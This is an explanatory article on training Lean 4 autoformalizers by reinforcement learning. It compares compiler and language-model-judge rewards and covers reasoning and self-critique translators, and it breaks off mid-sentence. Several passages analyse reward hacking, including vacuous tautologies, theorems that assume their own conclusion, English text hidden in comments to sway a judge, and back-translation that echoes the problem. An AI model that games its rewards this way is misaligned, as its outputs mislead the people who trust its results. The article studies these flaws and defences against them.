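# Reinforcement learning of autoformalizers with compiler and consistency rewards

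## Translating mathematical statements into Lean, and how a model is trained to do it

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Most recent work targets Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Users write a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's compiler accepts the code only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Mathlib, a library maintained by Lean users, provides definitions of prime numbers, groups, integrals and much else. Translating a statement without its proof is a separate task, and researchers call a model that does it an autoformalizer or a translator.

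Since 2025 several groups have trained translators by reinforcement learning. The model writes candidate translations, a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends on whether the Lean compiler accepts the statement and whether a second language model judges that it means the same as the original. The compiler check is exact, but the second model's judgment can be wrong, so training may also teach a translator to write mistranslations that the second model accepts.

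### What a Lean statement looks like

One problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, concerns positive integers x and y with 2^x · 3^y = 1296, and the task is to prove that x + y = 8. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, print its Lean version:

```
theorem amc12b_2004_p3 (x y : ℕ)
  (h₀ : 2 ^ x * 3 ^ y = 1296) : x + y = 8 := by sorry
```

The declaration opens with the word `theorem`, followed by a name. The first pair of brackets introduces x and y and gives them the type ℕ, the natural numbers. The next pair holds a hypothesis labelled `h₀`. The claim is everything between the last free-standing colon and `:=`. A proof normally goes after `:= by`, but the keyword `sorry` can stand in for a missing one. The compiler can then check the statement alone, and this compiler check tests whether every name exists, the syntax is right, and the types fit together.

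Even in this short example, the formal statement omits the word "positive", and Lean's ℕ includes zero. The omission is harmless here because 1296 = 2⁴ · 3⁴ and no other pair of exponents works, but a reader has to do that arithmetic to know it. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original, and checking this takes some mathematics.

Now a translation that compiles and is wrong. The problem defines S_n as the sum of the first n terms of a sequence a_n, gives the relation 2S_n/n + n = 2a_n + 1, and calls for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms differ by a constant. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a translator from 2025, produced the following statement, shown here with a new name for the theorem and with `u` for the sequence:

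```
theorem sequence_is_arithmetic (u : ℕ → ℝ)
  (ha : ∃ d, ∀ n, u (n + 1) = u n + d)
  (h : ∀ n, 2 * (∑ j in Finset.range n, u j) / n + n = 2 * u n + 1) :
  ∃ d, ∀ n, u (n + 1) = u n + d := by sorry
```

The hypothesis `ha` is the claim itself, so anyone can prove this theorem in one step by citing `ha`. The proof is valid because Lean allows a theorem to assume its conclusion. Lean also cannot check that the theorem matches the English sentence, because the compiler receives only the Lean text.

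On the same problem, the translator also made a less obvious mistake. It summed over `Finset.range n`, which runs from 0 to n − 1, but the problem's sum runs from 1 to n. Under that reading, the first few terms differ by 1/2 and then by 2/3. The sequence is therefore not arithmetic, so the Lean theorem is false and a prover could search forever without finding a proof.

Many such errors involve only a few characters. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists `(a*b*c)^(1/3)` among the typical errors of its translator. Without a type annotation, Lean treats 1/3 as whole-number division and rounds it down to 0, so the intended cube root becomes the constant 1. In another example, "the maximum of a is 10" becomes `a <= 10`, which loses the claim that a reaches 10. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) gives a longer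 example from the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates. The original problem describes a set S of rationals, closed under addition and multiplication, such that for every rational r exactly one of the following holds: r is in S, −r is in S, or r = 0. The model's translation used "or" but omitted "exactly one". The set of all rationals then satisfies every hypothesis, so the conclusion that S consists of the positive rationals is false.

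### Why a valid proof does not settle the matter

A proof assistant guarantees only the formal statement. As *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) puts it, "Lean certifies the theorem the model wrote", which may not be the theorem the user meant. This matters little in most theorem-proving research, because a human expert supplies the formal statement. But if a model supplies an unfaithful statement, even a rigorous proof of it is irrelevant.

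*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested translation and proving together by treating miniF2F as an Olympiad. The system had to read each problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the translation, and it earned no credit for proving a different theorem. Published accuracies on these problems were about 97% for the best translator and 70.8% for the prover, but the combined system solved 34.8%. The drop arose partly because language models had overestimated translation accuracy, and partly because miniF2F's official Lean statements are often easier than the original problems, so a more faithful translation was harder to prove.

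The same mathematical claim can have many Lean encodings, and there is no general algorithm for verifying that two differently built statements have the same content. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) therefore had human experts grade every translation in *ProofNet*. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) largely automated the translation of 430 graduate algebra exercises, but still found checking each exercise against its translation the most laborious step.

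### The benchmarks and how to read their numbers

Four collections of problems recur in the experiments on translators.

- miniF2F has 488 problems, from high-school exercises up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, split evenly into a validation and a test set. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, introduced it.
- ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks in analysis, algebra and topology.
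- PutnamBench covers the Putnam competition. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, released it with 640 problems, and later versions have somewhat more.
- Gaokao-Formal, which Yu and colleagues built, has 488 proof problems from China's college entrance examination and keeps the wordy ones that other collections leave out.

miniF2F needs some care. Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the English and the Lean in more than half of its problems, and 16 Lean statements that nobody can prove as they stand; they published a corrected version. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes miniF2F as saturated, but that refers to provers working from the Lean statements, a different skill from writing them.

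Many competition problems also ask for an answer, as in "Determine the value of the series", whereas a Lean theorem has to state a claim. miniF2F writes the known answer into the theorem. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, and PutnamBench keeps it in a separate definition so that a system can be required to find it. To train translators, Su and colleagues append the answer to the problem ("Show that the answer is 6"), because otherwise the model would have to solve the problem before translating it.

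Papers usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs passes a check. The result depends heavily on k. One model from Su and colleagues produced a compiling statement for 61.8% of Gaokao-Formal problems with one sample and 92.3% with eight. When the output also had to satisfy a language-model judge, the figures were 41.0% and 70.9%. A high pass@8 means a good translation is probably among the eight samples, but a user still has to find it.

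The papers on reinforcement learning often compare their translators with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Those baselines date from 2024 and 2025 and do not show what models of late 2026 can do. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations of 227 university-level statements. It accepted 83% of the translations from each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 21% of its own, which it made in a single attempt without tools.

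### Learning from pairs

The simplest way to train a translator is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on pairs of an informal statement x and a Lean statement y. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make each y more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It minimizes the loss −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), where π_θ is the probability the model assigns to the next token y_t given x and the preceding tokens y_<t. Because this loss measures only how well the model predicts the reference text, it does not reward an equally faithful statement that is worded differently, and one wrong symbol in a long statement adds little to the loss even if it ruins the meaning.

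Pairs of informal and formal statements are scarce because they are slow to write by hand. Zheng and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to formalize a statement and half as long to review it. For the harder Putnam problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues report 25 minutes to formalize and 10 to review. At 25 minutes each, the 20,000 pairs that Su and colleagues used for fine-tuning would take more than 8,000 hours to write.

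So machines generate most training pairs. One method is to have a model translate existing Lean theorems into English. Azerbayev and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex did this correctly 62.3% of the time, compared with 13.4% when translating English into Lean, so the method can produce passable English versions. Public collections have since grown to hundreds of thousands of entries of uneven quality.

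Ying and colleagues instead translated from English into Lean, and later work has continued to use their method of filtering the results. In 2024 they ran a translator over 327,870 problems from an online contest forum and applied two filters. The first kept the 205,079 outputs that compiled. For the second, the translator turned each of these Lean statements back into English, and a general language model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared this with the original problem and answered "same" or "different". This left 57,231 statements, about 28% of those that had compiled. Human experts studied the rejects, corrected some and added them to the training data, 341 over six rounds. In a final hand check of 95 statements, weighted by topic, about 93.5% were right.

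That project used a language model's judgment of meaning only to decide which data to keep. A year later, *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same pair of tests into a reward for reinforcement learning. Mistakes in the tests matter more in this role, because they affect what the model writes next instead of staying in a dataset where somebody can inspect them.

Expert iteration is an intermediate case between these two uses. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) describes the method for theorem provers. The model attempts many problems, its successful proofs are added to the training data, and it is fine-tuned on the enlarged set. The improved model then attempts the problems again. A translator can be trained with the same loop, using a filter for statements instead of a proof check.

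Kimina-Autoformalizer, which produced the statement above that assumes its own conclusion, was trained this way. Yu and colleagues treat it as the strongest translator before their own and credit expert iteration for its performance. When they gave it one attempt per problem on the miniF2F test set, 83% of its outputs compiled and 61% also satisfied a scoring system built on language models. On Gaokao-Formal, the figures were 50% and 21%. If an unfaithful statement passes the filter, expert iteration adds it to the next training set as a correct example, and more rounds do not fix this.

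### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Reinforcement learning requires no reference translations, only informal problems and a function that assigns each output a numerical reward. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for solving mathematics problems in ordinary language.

For each problem q, the current model samples a group of G different outputs. DeepSeekMath used 64 per problem; Su and colleagues used 8. The reward function scores every output, giving r₁ to r_G, and each score becomes an advantage, a measure of how far the output stands above or below its own group:

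$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a translator writes four Lean statements for one problem and only the last passes all tests, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each failure gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58, and the success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73. Training makes the fourth statement more likely and the other three less likely. A rarer success gets a larger advantage, about +2.65 for one success among eight outputs.

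If all four outputs fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) For this reason, Yu and colleagues sampled 14 outputs per problem before training and discarded the problems on which all 14 scored alike. Huang and colleagues found that one of their starting models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, almost never produced a correct translation and passed 0.1% of the time on their test of advanced problems. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight outputs would contain a success, so they first fine-tuned the model briefly on 1,000 pairs.

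The advantages then enter the objective, the quantity that training maximizes. Token t of output i contributes

$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the objective is the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each output and then over the G outputs in the group. Here ρ is a ratio: the probability the updated model gives to a token, divided by the probability it had when the model sampled the output. Raising ρ for the tokens of a good output raises the objective, and so does lowering it for a bad one. The clipping sets a limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good output that started at probability 0.50 earns no further gain once it passes 0.60, and in a bad output the pressure stops at 0.40. This keeps one batch of samples from dragging the model too far. It only matters when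 the model takes several training steps on the same batch; DeepSeekMath took one, at which point the ratio is still 1.

Every token of an output shares the same advantage. If a statement fails because of one wrong summation range, training lowers the probability of the correct hypotheses as well as the faulty symbol, and it distinguishes them only over many samples.

The last term is an optional penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the penalty's weight (0.04 in DeepSeekMath). For each token, the algorithm estimates the divergence as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Huang and colleagues left the penalty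 out, which saves computation and lets the translator move further from its starting point.

GRPO is based on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by omitting this network and instead compares each sample's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt, so it tends to need many samples per prompt.

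DeepSeekMath also describes GRPO and the earlier methods as using the same kind of update, a weighted sum of the parameter changes that would make particular outputs more probable. Supervised fine-tuning gives every reference text a weight of 1, while expert iteration in effect gives 1 to the outputs it keeps and 0 to the rest. GRPO weights each output according to its advantage, which can be negative, so a translator also learns from its failures. GRPO also always samples outputs from the current model.

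This arithmetic does not depend on why an output scored well. Suppose the judge wrongly rejected three of the four statements in the example, which were faithful but used an unusual encoding, and accepted the fourth, which assumed its own conclusion. The rewards are again 0, 0, 0, 1, and the circular statement receives the advantage of +1.73.

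## Combining the compiler check and the consistency judge in one reward

GRPO uses a single reward for each output, but a translation has to pass two tests. Suppose C is 1 if Lean accepts the statement and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if the judge considers it faithful and 0 otherwise. Some groups multiply C and S, others add them, and others replace S with a graded score that counts only if the statement compiles. The choice determines which defective outputs earn a reward, and therefore which ones training can reinforce.

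### Three reward formulas

Huang and colleagues reward only a full pass:

$$r = C \cdot S$$

An output earns 1 if it compiles and the judge accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The judge is DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model. Its prompt requires the English problem and the Lean statement to have exactly the same conditions and conclusions, and counts an empty or oddly formatted statement as false. If the judge's response contains no clear verdict, the program records "false". The program also strips comments from the Lean code before the judge reads it. Lean ignores comments, so a translator could otherwise copy the English problem into a comment, and the judge might approve the copy instead of the theorem.

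The training set consists of the 859 English statements in miniF2F and ProofNet. The reward never uses their Lean versions.

Yu and colleagues add the two verdicts instead:

$$r = C + S$$

The total is 0, 1 or 2. The judge, which they describe only as an auxiliary language model, answers "Appropriate" or "Inappropriate". They justify adding the two verdicts by saying that each is a separate requirement, because a prover cannot use a statement that does not compile, and proving an unfaithful statement does not solve the problem. They left the sum unweighted for simplicity, arguing that GRPO is insensitive to rescaling or simple weighting because it normalizes rewards within each group.

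The argument holds for rescaling, since doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, but not for weighting the two verdicts differently. If the judge's verdict counted three times as much as the compiler's, an output that satisfied only the judge would earn 3 and an output that only compiled would earn 1, whereas with equal weights they would tie. The weights cancel out only when only one of the two verdicts varies within the group. Yu and colleagues do call weighting schemes a reasonable direction for future work.

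Su and colleagues use the compiler as a gate in front of a graded score:

$$r = C \cdot s(y, y^*), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Here y is the translator's output and y* is a reference translation from the training data. The judge, Gemini Flash 3, scores how closely the two Lean statements agree in meaning. Its prompt tells it to give 1.0 for identical meaning, 0.7–0.9 for harmless differences, 0.3–0.6 for partial translations with real errors, and 0.0–0.2 for wrong or unrelated statements. The Putnam translation that left out "exactly one" received 0.5.

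The translator never receives the reference, but the method still needs paired data, as supervised fine-tuning does. If a reference is unfaithful, an output with the same error can score 1.0 while a faithful one scores lower.

The three set-ups also differ in scale and starting point:

| | Huang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general coding model | Kimina-Autoformalizer | Qwen3-8B, before or after fine-tuning on 20,000 pairs |
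| Training problems | 859 | about 32,000 | about 16,000 |
| Outputs per problem | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| KL weight β | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Each KL weight suits the model that training started from. Huang and colleagues started mainly from a model that translated poorly, so they had little reason to keep it close to its original behavior. Yu and colleagues started from a strong translator, which could get worse if it moved far from its original behavior. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

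### One group of outputs under each reward

A Putnam problem from 1964 asks into how many regions n great circles in general position divide a sphere. The answer is n² − n + 2. One of the models that Su and colleagues trained translated it as follows:

```
theorem putnam_1964_b4 : ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
  (n ^ 2 - n + 2 : ℕ) = n ^ 2 - n + 2 := by sorry
```

The statement compiles, but it is vacuous because it only equates a number with itself and includes no circles or sphere. The judge gave it 0.0.

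Suppose a translator writes four outputs for this problem. One fails both tests, and one is the tautology above. Another expresses the problem correctly but uses a name that Mathlib does not contain, so the judge accepts it but the compiler rejects it. The last passes both tests. Each cell below shows the reward, then the advantage under the standard GRPO formula, assuming that the graded judge gives the tautology 0 and the good translation 1.

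| Output | Product C·S | Sum C + S | Gated score C·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −1.41 | 0 → −0.58 |
| Vacuous, compiles | 0 → −0.58 | 1 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 |
| Judged consistent, does not compile | 0 → −0.58 | 1 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 |
| Passes both tests | 1 → +1.73 | 2 → +1.41 | 1 → +1.73 |

All three rewards favor the good translation. The product and the gated score also make the tautology less likely, while the sum leaves its probability unchanged.

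The rewards differ more when the group contains no good translation. If the last output also fails both tests, the product gives all four outputs a reward of 0, and the model does not change. The sum gives rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Training then makes the two outputs that pass one test more likely. That may be useful for the statement that does not compile, since it has the right content and needs only a repair, but the tautology has no correct content to repair.

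The gated score gives no update here if the tautology scores exactly 0. If it scores 0.1 and the others 0, its advantage is +1.73, the same as a perfect translation would receive in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the score. The judge did give a score of 0.1 to a translation that replaced a claim about density with a much weaker one. However, Su and colleagues list reward normalization as disabled in their settings. Without the division, a score of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a score of 1.

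The same comparison works with probabilities. Suppose a genuine attempt compiles with probability c, satisfies the judge with probability s, and does both with probability p. A vacuous statement always compiles, and the judge wrongly accepts it with probability q. Under the product, the vacuous statement earns more on average if q > p. Under the sum, it earns 1 + q on average and the genuine attempt earns c + s, so the vacuous statement earns more if q > c + s − 1. Since p is always at least c + s − 1, the threshold for q is never higher under the sum than under the product. With c = 0.6, s = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 under the product and 0.1 under the sum.

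This analysis of incentives does not show that a translator trained on the sum will behave this way. GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, so if a translator rarely writes tautologies, they will rarely be reinforced. The sum and the product also give identical advantages whenever every output in the group compiles, because rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2 normalize to the same values as 0, 0, 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues started from a translator whose outputs usually compiled on miniF2F, so many of their groups were probably close to this case. They used the sum and report that, after GRPO, their translator passed both tests more often than its starting model on all three benchmarks.

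The same incentive exists in program verification, where a model writes a formal specification of what a program should do and a verifier checks the program against it. *SpecRL* (2026) describes vacuous specifications as a local optimum, because a vacuous specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. Its reward therefore gives 0 to trivial conditions such as "ensures true", which hold for any program. A fixed rule can catch that phrase, but the great-circles tautology has the form of an ordinary theorem, so the judge is needed to reject it.

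### Later designs

Later work has mostly kept the product of the compiler and consistency scores. *ReForm* (2025) uses it to reward the final statement and adds separate rewards for accurate self-criticism at intermediate steps.

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (*MathForm*, 2026) also multiply the compiler and judge scores, with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 367,000 machine-checked pairs, then applied reinforcement learning to 3,000 problems, with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit. If a token in a good output starts at probability 0.50, DAPO can keep raising its probability until it reaches 0.64, instead of 0.60. Su and colleagues set the same limits. DAPO also averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so a long output counts for more than a short one.

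*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) bases its reward on back-translation instead of a compiler or a judge. A second model, which stays fixed during training, translates the Lean output back into English. An embedding model turns the original and the back-translation into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. This gives a graded score without reference translations and avoids waiting for Lean.

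The reward can also be high for text that is not Lean. When an output resembled English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original problem word for word, so the output received a perfect score regardless of the translation's quality. Shebzukhov calls this reward hacking and says compiler feedback would be the most valuable next addition. Under either the product or the gated score, such an output would score zero unless it compiled.

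### Groups in which every output scores the same

The product of the two rewards gives no signal until the model produces an output that passes both checks, so Huang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct before reinforcement learning. Rewarding compilation alone would have helped little, because only 0.2% of the original model's outputs compiled on their test of advanced problems.

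Qwen2.5-Coder needed no such preparation. Before training, it passed both tests on 22.5% of miniF2F problems and 4.0% of ProofNet problems with one attempt per problem. If every problem were equally hard, a group of four outputs would contain at least one success 64% of the time on miniF2F and 15% of the time on ProofNet. The true shares were lower because successes cluster on easier problems, but they were enough for training to start.

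Problems that are too easy also waste computation. Yu and colleagues applied their filter of 14 trial outputs to problems from a public collection and an in-house set of Gaokao questions. They then added 8,000 random Lean Workbook problems, bringing the total to about 32,000.

A filter of this kind also discards some hard problems, which are useful because the model learns the most from a rare success on them. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a problem, the chance that 14 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so a success-or-failure filter would discard about half of such problems. At a 1% success rate, it would discard 87%.

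The choice of reward also affects which problems a filter keeps. If some outputs for a problem compile and others do not, but none is faithful, a filter based on the sum keeps the problem, while one based on the product removes it. Groups from such a problem can look like the 0, 1, 1, 0 example, and training on them rewards compilation more than meaning until a faithful output appears.

Pu and colleagues filter problems both before and during training. They first drew about 20,000 candidates from the problems that their data-generation system had failed to translate in up to three rounds, and kept those that were hard but within the fine-tuned model's reach. They also removed problems with several reasonable formalizations, because right and wrong are poorly defined for them. During training, DAPO discards any group without both a success and a failure. This removes problems that the model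 has mastered since the first filter was applied.

### The cost of judging

Every output needs a compiler run, and many also need a call to a language model. Huang and colleagues sample four outputs for each of 859 problems and make three passes over the data, which implies about 10,300 outputs to score. A single pass produces 128,000 outputs in Su and colleagues' setup and about 448,000 in Yu and colleagues'.

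With the product or the gated score, running Lean first can save judge calls, since an output that does not compile earns 0 regardless of the judge's verdict. The saving is largest early in training. Before any training, 19.9% of the outputs that Su and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-8B on Gaokao-Formal compiled, so running Lean first would have avoided about four in five judge calls. For their best model, 77.6% compiled, which would reduce the saving to less than a quarter of the calls. The sum requires a judge call for every output, because one that does not compile can still earn a point from the judge. Yu and colleagues instead ran the checks in parallel.

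A smaller judge also makes the reward faster to compute. Pu and colleagues evaluated their finished translator with gpt-oss-120b but trained it with the 20-billion-parameter version, which is faster but was somewhat less accurate on their human-labelled test. Shebzukhov's back-translation reward, which uses no judge, still took an average of 23.5 seconds per training step, most of it spent running the back-translator.

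### Problems that ask for a value

Some failures come from the problem itself. One Lean Workbook problem reads "Determine the value of the infinite series" and gives the sum of k²/2^k from k = 1 to infinity. The correct translation has to state the value:

```
theorem lean_workbook :
  ∑' k : ℕ, (k ^ 2 : ℝ) / 2 ^ k = 6 := by sorry
```

The Lean sum starts at k = 0, which doesn't change its value because that term is 0. The number 6 appears nowhere in the problem. To find it, the translator has to recall or derive that the sum of k²x^k is x(1 + x)/(1 − x)³ and then set x to 1/2. If it writes 4 instead, the theorem is false but still compiles. It could also write only that the sum equals some real number s, which is vacuous. A strict judge rejects both, so the whole group may fail even if the model has translated everything else correctly.

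Su and colleagues found that GRPO without the answers produced consistently poor translations of such problems. To remedy this, they append the answer to the problem, which they call answer injection. A program finds the answer by searching the Lean reference for 12 types of pattern.

Answer injection needs a reference translation, or at least a known answer, for every problem of this kind, so it loses part of the advantage of training on English problems alone. Pu and colleagues instead removed purely numerical exercises from their pool before building the training data. This avoids the problem of missing answers, but the translator trains on fewer examples of a common type of competition problem.

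## Translators that reason or criticise themselves before the final statement

A translator can write an analysis, or a draft and a criticism of it, before its final Lean statement. A language model predicts each token from all the preceding ones, so this earlier text changes the probabilities of the tokens in the final statement. The AI company StepFun trained a translator to analyze the problem before it writes any Lean. The ReForm translator writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it. A translator from Peking University and the company Meituan calls the compiler and two judges while it writes, and continues from their reports. All three translators learned from written examples first, and the Peking University and Meituan group never used GRPO, so the experiments give some idea of what the examples taught and what reinforcement learning added.

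### Eight steps from English to Lean

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, argue that a translator needs to know how Lean expresses mathematical objects and to be able to work out what a problem describes. They illustrate both abilities with a problem in which a customer wants at least 550 donuts, sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen. The least she can pay is $344.54, for 46 dozen. Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote that n must be a multiple of 12 and at least 550, but it set the total price at n × 7.49, which charges the price of a dozen for each donut. The smallest such n is 552, so the bill comes to $4,134.48. Claude 4, a general model, represented the purchase correctly but called a Lean function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that does not exist.

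Wu and colleagues built a separate dataset for each ability. For the one on Lean knowledge, they took about 256,000 problems from NuminaMath-1.5, a public collection of competition mathematics, and had Kimina-Autoformalizer translate each one 16 times. They discarded the outputs that did not compile, grouped the rest with BEq, which tests whether Lean can prove two statements from each other, and drew one statement from the largest group. This majority vote works if correct translations agree more often than wrong ones. On FormalMATH-Lite, a benchmark of 425 problems, the vote raised the share of Kimina's translations that matched the reference from 35.1% to 45.9%. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to remove trivial and self-contradictory statements, which left about 183,000 pairs of problems and Lean statements.

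The reasoning dataset is much smaller, with 5,800 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a problem together with a reviewed Lean translation and wrote the reasoning that leads from one to the other, following a template of eight steps. The finished translator follows the same steps. One test problem states that the quotient ring ℤ₃[x]/(x³ + x² + c) is a field if and only if c = 2, and the 7-billion-parameter model handled it like this:

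1. It restated the problem briefly.
2. It identified the logical structure, an "if and only if", which Lean writes as `↔`.
3. It explained the concepts: finite field, polynomial ring, ideal, quotient ring, field.
4. It listed the objects that Lean needs and their types. For example, c belongs to `ZMod 3`, the integers modulo 3.
5. It chose the library imports.
6. It listed likely difficulties in Lean, such as converting an element of `ZMod 3` into a polynomial.
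7. It matched each concept to a Lean expression: `span` for the ideal, `IsField` for the property of being a field.
8. It assembled the complete statement, with `IsField` applied to the quotient ring on the left of `↔` and `c = 2` on the right.

Kimina-Autoformalizer, which writes no reasoning, tried to define ℤ₃ as the set of solutions of x³ − 1 = 0, and its output did not compile.

The prompt forbids Claude from analysing how to prove the theorem and tells it to write as though it had not seen the Lean code. The traces are therefore explanations of a known translation, without the mistaken attempts that a real search would contain.

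Wu and colleagues trained the translator in three stages. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a general reasoning model, on the 183,000 pairs with the reasoning part left empty, and then on the 5,800 traces. Finally, they ran GRPO on the same 5,800 problems, sampling 32 outputs per problem and giving a reward of 1 to any statement that BEq matched to the reference. This reward uses no language-model judge, but it requires a reference for every problem and rejects some faithful statements. The training problems include miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench, so none of those can serve as a test of this translator.

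### What the traces contributed

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the training recipe by retraining the 7-billion-parameter model with that part changed. They tested each version on 174 problems from ProverBench and 100 combinatorics problems from CombiBench. The figures are the percentages of problems for which at least one output matched the reference.

| Version | ProverBench, 1 output | ProverBench, 16 outputs | CombiBench, 1 output | CombiBench, 16 outputs |
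|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 25.1 | 37.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| No knowledge pairs | 24.5 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| No reasoning traces | 21.8 | 25.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Traces from Claude 4, no template | 21.8 | 33.3 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer as starting model | 21.4 | 30.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 |

The reasoning traces made the largest difference, mostly when the model produced 16 outputs. On ProverBench, going from one output to 16 added 12.8 points with the full recipe but only 3.5 without traces. A model that translates directly seems to write nearly the same statement each time, while reasoning leads it to different encodings. Reinforcement learning on the same 5,800 problems did not make up for the missing traces, which fits how GRPO works, since near-identical outputs tend to earn the same reward.

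By contrast, removing the 183,000 knowledge pairs lowered the ProverBench score by only one problem out of 174 with 16 outputs. Before any of this training, the model scored 5.4% with one output, and 5,800 traces and reinforcement learning were enough to raise that to 24.5%.

The row for Claude 4 shows whether the kind of reasoning matters. Wu and colleagues asked Claude 4 to translate the problems with its own extended reasoning and kept the outputs that matched the references. They found that it often tried to solve the problem. In one example, the task is to prove that a − b is a multiple of 4, given (11111 + a)(11111 − b) = 123456789. Claude multiplied out the left side, computed 11111² = 123454321, reduced the equation modulo 4, stopped partway, and then wrote a correct Lean statement that used none of this work. A smaller model that imitates such traces learns to spend its reasoning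 on algebra.

The lower score may also reflect differences in the training data. The template yields a trace for every problem because Claude is given the translation. Direct distillation yields one only when Claude translates the problem correctly unaided, and Claude 4 matched the reference on only 20.8% of FormalMATH-Lite problems in one attempt. The directly distilled set was therefore probably smaller and easier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the template.

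Reinforcement learning then raised the average single-output score across the three benchmarks from 25.8% to 30.3%. The final 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.5% on FormalMATH-Lite and 26.7% on ProverBench, compared with 35.1% and 13.3% for Kimina-Autoformalizer. Its lead is larger on ProverBench, which is further from its training data. On CombiBench it scored 6.9%, below Claude 4's 9.7%.

### Drafting, criticizing and revising

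StepFun's translator reasons first and then commits to a statement, while *ReForm* lets the model revise its statement. The model writes a draft S₁ and a critique C₁ that ends in "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the verdict is "Incorrect", it writes a new draft S₂ based on the problem, the old draft and the critique, and continues until a critique ends in "Correct". One model produces all of this in one continuous output, without feedback from Lean or a separate judge while it writes.

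One chosen example is the problem of finding which x gives the minimum of x² − 14x + 3, with the instruction to show that it is 7. The first draft states that the value at 7 is at most the value at every real x. The critique rejects this because the draft "does not explicitly state that x = 7 is the minimizer". The second draft adds that any x with the same value as 7 must equal 7, and the next critique accepts it. The revision is reasonable, because "what value of x" suggests there is only one. But the stated objection is weak, since the first draft already expresses that 7 is a minimizer and lacks only the claim that it is unique.

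The model first learns the format from 447,508 worked examples of up to three rounds each, generated by a system built on the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The first draft passed in 83% of them, so most show a critique approving a good statement. Reinforcement learning then used only 2,048 problems, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, with 16 outputs per problem.

### Giving each round its own credit

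Ordinary GRPO would give every token of such an output the same advantage. If the final statement failed, training would discourage an accurate critique in the first round along with the bad revision that followed. If the final statement passed, training would not penalize empty critiques.

ReForm therefore uses two kinds of reward. The final statement receives r_task = 1 if it compiles and CriticLean-14B, a model trained to judge translations, accepts it. Each critique of a draft receives r_aux = 1 if Qwen3-235B-A22B judges it correct. A critique that reports a nonexistent error, misses a real one or approves a faulty draft receives 0.

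The algorithm then works backward from the end of the output and computes a return for each round:

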